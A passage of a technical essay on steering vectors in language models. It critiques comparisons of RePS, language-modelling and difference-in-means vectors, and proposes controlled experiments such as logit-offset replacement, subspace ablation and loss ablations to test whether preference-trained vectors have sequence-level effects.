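General human preferences may be too varied for any single vector to capture. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) compared static vectors with an adapter that computes a new correction from the hidden state at each token by strengthening or weakening selected features of a sparse autoencoder. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and UltraFeedback, a large collection of preferred and rejected responses to varied prompts. The table shows SimPO loss on held-out pairs, where lower is better.

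| Method | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.99 |
| Best static vector from hidden states | 5.64 |
| Best static vector from autoencoder features | 5.39 |
| Context-dependent adapter | 2.58 |
| Training all the model's weights | 2.19 |

The better static vector achieved 36% of the adapter's improvement, but that figure may overstate how much it learned about preferences. With Ferrao and colleagues' training settings, a model that gave both responses in every pair the same average log-probability per token would have a loss of 5.01. A vector could therefore lower the loss from 6.99 towards 5.01 just by making the model less confident about every token, without favouring the preferred responses.

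Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a static vector lacks the capacity for such varied preferences. They extend this conclusion to trained vectors such as BiPO's, but didn't test any. Their static vectors were average differences between preferred and rejected responses at the last token, while the adapter had roughly 150 million weights and was trained directly on the preference loss. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of adapting to context from the effects of training and size.

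The averaged hidden states may also have contained little information about which responses were preferred. A linear classifier trained on the last token's state at the same layer distinguished preferred from rejected responses with 54.75% accuracy. On 200 test examples, that is too close to 50% to rule out chance. A static vector trained on the same loss would be a fairer comparison and could do considerably better.

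Training on whole-response preferences can favour style over concepts. When Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to features for style and formatting, such as lists, markdown and punctuation, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.63. Some of the style features concern the structure of a response, but others may be little more than preferences for certain symbols.

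None of the static vectors in these experiments were trained with a preference objective. The sentence-recovery vectors were trained with language modelling, the objective that Wu and colleagues associate with word embeddings, yet a fixed logit offset did not come close to matching them. One vector can have effects that no fixed logit offset could produce, but these experiments don't show whether a given RePS vector does.

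## Which experiments would settle the question?

Eight tests on matched pairs of vectors could show whether RePS vectors have more context-dependent, coordinated effects than language-modelling vectors. Similar tests have been run for some of these, mostly on other kinds of vector, and the rest are new. A short literature search, mainly for offset replacement and ablations of the RePS loss, found no study that had run either in full on preference-trained vectors.

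### Making the comparison fair

Training with RePS and with the language-modelling objective should use the same prompts, preferred responses, layer and token positions. The random seeds should also match, so that each pair of vectors starts from the same values and is trained on the examples in the same order. Several seeds are needed to separate the effect of the objective from variation between runs. If two RePS vectors with different seeds have a cosine of 0.6, a cosine of 0.6 between a RePS vector and a language-modelling vector does not show that the objective had an effect.

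Equal training is harder to define because RePS scores both responses twice, while language modelling scores one response once. The same number of updates therefore takes roughly four times as much computation with RePS. One solution is to save both vectors after, say, 36, 72, 144 and 216 updates and compare them at each stage. If text generated with the language-modelling vector also becomes more coherent after more updates, the amount of training may explain the published samples.

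The settings should not favour either objective. Wu and colleagues searched the same grid of settings for both, using three concepts. To choose these, they trained RePS vectors on ten concepts and kept the three whose scores best tracked the average, which may have biased the search towards settings that suit RePS. A new study could choose the concepts for its search before training any vectors.

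The comparison also has to match how far each vector shifts the activations, which depends on the vector's length as well as on α. Wu and colleagues' formula also adds a single learned number to every coordinate, so the calculation has to include that number. As a precedent, *Steering Awareness* (2025) separates direction from magnitude by rescaling all the vectors to the same length when it compares extraction methods.

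Im and Li's comparison shows why experiments should control for steering strength. They steered at the same layer with every method and chose each vector's multiplier on a validation set, which is good practice. But the multipliers ranged only from 0.5 to 3, and their principal component analysis vectors had length 1, while the difference-in-means vectors kept their natural length. Part of the advantage they report for difference-in-means may therefore come from stronger steering.

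A second comparison should find the strength at which each vector reaches the same concept score, for example 1.0 out of 2, and then compare fluency and instruction-following on new prompts. Matching the vectors' size is not enough, because one vector may express the concept more strongly at the same size and do more damage as a result. Bao and colleagues' method of learning the factor during training doesn't replace this step, since training with each objective may produce a different strength.

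The tests should compare the vectors' effects as well as their directions, because Braun found that difference-in-means vectors from different prompt formats had distinct directions but steered about equally well. The table shows what each reading predicts. If Wu and colleagues' suggestion is right, language-modelling vectors should give the results in the middle column and RePS vectors those in the right column.

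| Test | Token-level prediction | Sequence-level prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vector with a fixed logit offset | The offset recovers nearly all of the effect | The offset recovers little of the effect |
| Remove the part of the vector in the span of its top token rows | The effect falls much more than after a matched random removal | The effect falls about as much as after a matched random removal |
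| Steer with that part alone | Most of the effect remains | Little of the effect remains |
| Add the vector at only some positions | It works only where the model is choosing a token | It also works through earlier prompt tokens |
| Train on pairs with the same words in a different order | New answers show no preference for either order | New answers follow the preferred order |
| Compare word-based concepts with length, structure and tone | Steering is weak wherever a property needs different words in different contexts | Steering works for those properties too |
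| Measure the text as strength rises | Favoured words crowd out grammar early | Grammar survives longer at the same concept score |
| Drop parts of the RePS loss | An offset recovers most of the effect for every version | Dropping the responsible part makes an offset recover more |

### Replacing the vector with a logit offset

The most direct test of the functional claim is to find the fixed offset that best imitates the vector and use it instead. Run the model with and without the vector on the same texts. At position t, let zₜ be the unsteered logits and pₜ the steered probabilities. Then adjust the offset o until the probabilities

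qₜ = softmax(zₜ + o)

are as close as possible to pₜ on average. A suitable measure of closeness is the KL divergence from pₜ to qₜ, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Its slope with respect to the offset for token k is

average over t of [qₜ(k) − pₜ(k)]

At the best fit, the offset gives each token the same average probability as the vector does, so they differ only in where those tokens become likely. Anything the offset fails to reproduce must come from how the vector's effect depends on context.

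Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, many of which rarely occur in any sample. The fit therefore needs a small penalty on large offsets and a check on new texts. The fit should cover both steered and unsteered responses, as Cheng and colleagues' circuit analysis did, along with text generated with the offset applied, which may differ from both.

The next step is to generate answers with the offset in place of the vector and score them. If the concept score is 0.10 without steering, 0.75 with the vector and 0.30 with the offset, the offset recovers

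(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) ≈ 31%

Vectors with known behaviour can calibrate this figure. Recovery should be close to 100% for a vector added after the last layer and close to zero for a function vector that produces antonyms. An offset fitted to a vector for some other concept should also recover almost nothing.

The closest published experiment uses logit biases without a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) counted which tokens are unusually common in texts with a given property. At each step, they added a constant to the logits of whichever of the model's most likely next tokens were most typical of the property. With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model found the intended reading level in 84.5% of rewritten texts, compared with 37.1% for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%.

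Prompting was a weak baseline because the model had no instruction tuning. The set of boosted tokens also depended on the model's candidates at each step, so the bias was not quite a fixed offset. Still, these results suggest that simple preferences for certain tokens can control properties that readers perceive in a whole text.

High recovery in the offset test wouldn't prove that the vector works as an offset, because different mechanisms can produce the same score. Reporting how well the offset matches the steered model's predictions would therefore help. Suppose the average KL divergence is 0.80 between the steered and unsteered models and 0.60 between the steered model and the model with the offset. The offset then accounts for only 25% of the change in predictions, even if it recovers 90% of the concept score.

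Low recovery would show that the vector's effects depend on context, but not that they are coordinated, because a fixed offset would also fail to reproduce the effects of a vector that only made the model more confident.

### Removing the token part, or keeping only that part

Two more tests address the geometric claim. After subtracting the average unembedding row from every row, let P be the projection onto the span of the k rows with the highest cosine with v. P splits v into a token part, Pv, and a remainder, v − Pv. An experimenter can then rescale each part to the length of v and steer with it alone. Gemma uses the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding rows, so the split covers both meanings of "word embedding".

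Removing v's component in a random k-dimensional subspace is too lenient a control, because the top rows were already the ones closest to v. The table shows how much of a random vector each subspace would contain in Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions) if token rows pointed in random directions.

| Number of rows, k | Share of squared length in a random subspace | Share of squared length in the span of the top k rows |
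|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 87% |

With 50 rows, removing the token part would take away about eleven times as much of the vector as the random removal, even if the vector had nothing to do with tokens. With 1,000 rows, the token part would contain nearly the whole vector, so the test would have little meaning. The number of rows, k, should therefore be small, and the results should hold across several values of k.

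A stricter control removes as much of v as removing the token part does. It takes a random direction, tilts it towards v until it captures the same share of v as the token subspace, and removes v's component along it. The remaining vector has the same length as v − Pv and the same cosine with v, but the removed direction was chosen without reference to tokens. If removing the token part hurts steering much more than this control does, the token directions matter.

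The studies of RePS don't report this subspace test, but Cheng and colleagues ran a similar one by deleting coordinates from refusal vectors. When they deleted coordinates at random as a control, most of the effect remained until about 40% of the coordinates were gone. In Llama, a difference-in-means vector with only nine of its 3,072 coordinates left was only about 5% less effective at bypassing refusals.

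Because of this redundancy, the removal test should be paired with a test of the token part alone. If steering survives the removal and the token part also steers well by itself, the vector contains the effect twice, and the removal result doesn't show that the token directions were inactive. If steering survives and the token part does nothing by itself, the token directions were probably unimportant. If neither part works alone, the effect depends on their combination.

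Editing a vector can also push hidden states outside the range that later layers normally handle. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that usable hidden states lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers decode them less reliably as steering moves them away from it. If so, v − Pv might fail because restoring its length moves the states too far, rather than because it lacks the token part. Running the test with and without restored length, and measuring how far the steered states lie from ordinary ones, would help detect this.

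Even a clear result would settle only the geometric claim. If the token part, Pv, works well, later layers may still respond to it differently in different contexts. Fitting an offset to Pv would test whether they do. If the token part fails at layer 10, representational drift may be the reason.

### Adding the vector at only some positions

The tests so far apply v at every position. A fixed offset can affect only the token that the model is choosing at that position, so restricting the positions gives sharp predictions. The model chooses the first generated token from the hidden state of the last prompt token, which makes three conditions useful:

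- v at every prompt token except the last
- v only at the last prompt token
- v only at the positions after it

If the steering vector v acts as a fixed offset, the prompt condition will have no effect, the last-token condition will directly change only the first word, and adding v at later positions will preserve nearly all of the effect. If v works by changing what later tokens attend to, the prompt condition should also steer the answer. A random vector of the same length, added at the same positions, can serve as a control. Each condition needs to be tested over its own range of steering strengths.

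Recomputing the stored keys and values without the steering vector v after the first ten generated words would again show whether those words alone have a lasting effect.

In a related attempt to improve scores, Wu and colleagues limited steering to certain steps, or stopped it after a set number, and found negligible gains. They don't report scores for each schedule, so we can't tell how much of the effect survived with less steering. They also trained a variable strength for each hidden state, with little benefit. This fits Cai and colleagues' evidence that varying the strength helps fixed vectors mainly near the output.

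*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares constant vectors from two training losses and difference-in-means, and varies whether steering covers only the response or the question as well. A new study could extend this design by adding RePS, which would complete the comparison needed here.

The experiment should use vectors trained at every position, because earlier prompt-only results show that restricting the positions during training produces a different kind of vector. However, these vectors might fail when applied only to the prompt because they were never trained under that condition, so a failure there would not rule out context-dependent effects.

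### Taking word choice out of the training signal

The two responses in each existing preference pair use different words, so training can succeed by learning vocabulary. A proposed alternative is to make the rejected response by scrambling the words of the preferred one.

The gradient for a last-layer vector depends on the difference between actual and expected token counts. If one response is a scrambled copy of the other and the two have equal weight, their actual counts cancel. Only the expected counts still differ, because the model predicts different words after scrambled text. Training a last-layer vector on the same pairs would show how much a fixed offset could gain from that difference.

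Scrambling individual words would work badly with RePS, however, because the model already assigns the ordered text a much higher probability. Suppose a 20-token response has a log-probability of −60 and its scrambled version has −140. The weight β⁺ is then 1, Δ⁺ is −3 + 7 = 4, and the scalar that multiplies this pair's gradient starts at only 0.018.

The suppression term has the opposite problem. Its weight, β⁻, is 80, so training would strongly favor a v whose removal makes the model prefer scrambled text. The resulting vector might encode little more than ordinary fluency.

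Reordering whole sentences avoids most of this. For example, the preferred response could state its conclusion first, and the rejected one could contain the same sentences with the conclusion last. Both would be readable and have similar probabilities. Half the vectors should be trained on the reverse preference, so that any small difference in fluency doesn't always favour the same order.

The experiment tests whether steered answers to new questions put the conclusion where the preferred training responses put it. The baseline is a vector trained with a language-modelling objective on only the preferred responses. If it does equally well, learning where to put the conclusion doesn't require a preference objective.

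A positive result would show what preference training can learn when word choice doesn't distinguish the two responses in a pair. It wouldn't show that the original RePS vectors encode anything similar, since their training pairs differed in vocabulary, which is easier to learn.

### Words, length, structure and tone

If preference training adds something at the sequence level, it should outperform language modelling by a wider margin on concepts that depend on more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues' twenty rules are a good starting point because programs can check most of them. They include rules about particular symbols, such as hashtags, and rules about placement, such as a postscript at the end or a fixed closing sentence.

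They used these rules to test suppression, and neither objective was consistently better. In ordinary prompts, language-modelling vectors scored higher in five of six combinations of model and layer. When prompts told the model to ignore its system instructions, RePS vectors scored higher in five of six. These scores are averaged over all twenty rules and cover only negative steering, so they don't show which vectors could produce a given structure.

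A new study could train vectors to produce each property and compare the objectives within each group of concepts, because some properties are hard to steer with any vector, as Subbiah and colleagues found for writing traits. The groups also don't reliably indicate how a vector produces a property. All-lowercase text is a property of the whole response, yet an offset against capitalised tokens could produce it. An and colleagues' results for politeness raise the same doubt about tone. Running the offset test on every concept would avoid guessing which ones need a sequence-level direction.

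Experiments should control for answer length separately. Wu and colleagues found that leaving the end-of-text token out of training raised steering scores, possibly because their judge gave longer answers higher scores. Reporting word counts and cutting answers to equal lengths before judging other properties would reduce this effect.

### Measuring how the text breaks down

Researchers should measure whether steering produces coherent fragments or repeated words across many concepts and steering strengths. Simple programs can count repeated three-word sequences and the number of different words in each answer. An unsteered model can be used to calculate the probability of the text, but this should never be the only measure, because language models often assign high probabilities to repetition. People who don't know which vector produced each answer should rate a sample for grammar and topic.

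Kirk and colleagues considered several steering strengths when choosing among 32 BiPO vectors they had trained. They selected one using a score that combined coherence with how steadily steering changed the model's behaviour. A comparison of objectives would do better to report the two measures separately, because a combined score can hide different kinds of failure.

Xu and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison without a judge model. They trained vectors with both a language-modelling objective and RePS, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question, they took one answer with the concept, A, and one without it, B. They then calculated

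preference = log P(A) − log P(B)

utility = log[(P(A) + P(B)) / (1 − P(A) − P(B))]

As the steering factor grew, preference rose almost linearly at first, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero steering and fell on either side. Xu and colleagues describe the curves as highly similar across steering vectors and two ways of changing the weights, so the curves give no evidence of a failure specific to one objective.

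But their utility measure is not a general measure of fluency. If the two answers have log-probabilities of −50 and −48, the utility is −47.9, almost exactly the log-probability of the likelier answer. It can fall because the model shifts probability to other good answers. Scoring fixed texts also can't detect a model that becomes repetitive when generating text, so the same vectors would need tests on generated text.

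Better fluency would not show that a vector is sequence-level either. A weak fixed offset barely disturbs the text, so fluency needs to be compared at equal concept scores. Even then, a vector might preserve grammar because it contains less of the training text's common vocabulary, without encoding any property of the whole response.

### Taking the RePS loss apart

If the two kinds of vector still differ under matched conditions, further experiments would need to identify which part of RePS causes the difference. The candidates are the contrast with a rejected response, division by length, the weight β⁺, and the term that removes the vector's direction. These parts interact, so dropping one at a time may not isolate the effect of each.

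In the earlier example, the preferred response had 20 tokens, the rejected one had 30, and β⁺ was 15. The next table shows the weight on each response's gradient in the positive half of the printed loss.

| Version of the loss | Preferred response relative to rejected response |
|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 to 1 |
| Without division by length | 15 to 1 |
| With β⁺ fixed at 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Without either | 1 to 1 |
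| Without the contrast | Preferred response only |

Removing the contrast might change almost nothing in the original version, where it has very little influence, but could change a great deal when β⁺ is fixed at 1. An experiment should therefore train all four combinations, with and without the contrast and with and without the weight. Otherwise, researchers might wrongly conclude that the contrast never matters.

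Another control is to train one vector on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones, both with the language-modelling loss, and subtract the second from the first. If this difference behaves like a RePS vector, the benefit comes from having contrasting examples rather than from a loss that compares whole responses.

Published work covers only parts of this design. Wu et al. tried training without negative steering and dropped it because of its performance, but give no figures. Cheng et al. and Bao et al. trained preference vectors without the removal term, but neither group compared them with otherwise identical vectors trained with it. Lee et al. didn't train a length-normalised version of their tutor vector.

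Every version of the loss needs its own matched strengths and saved checkpoints, because changing the loss may also change the vector's length or how fast it trains. The experiment should then run the offset test alongside the measures of repetition. If dropping one part of the loss changes how the text breaks down but not how much an offset recovers, that part explains the samples at α = 40 without making the vector more sequence-level.
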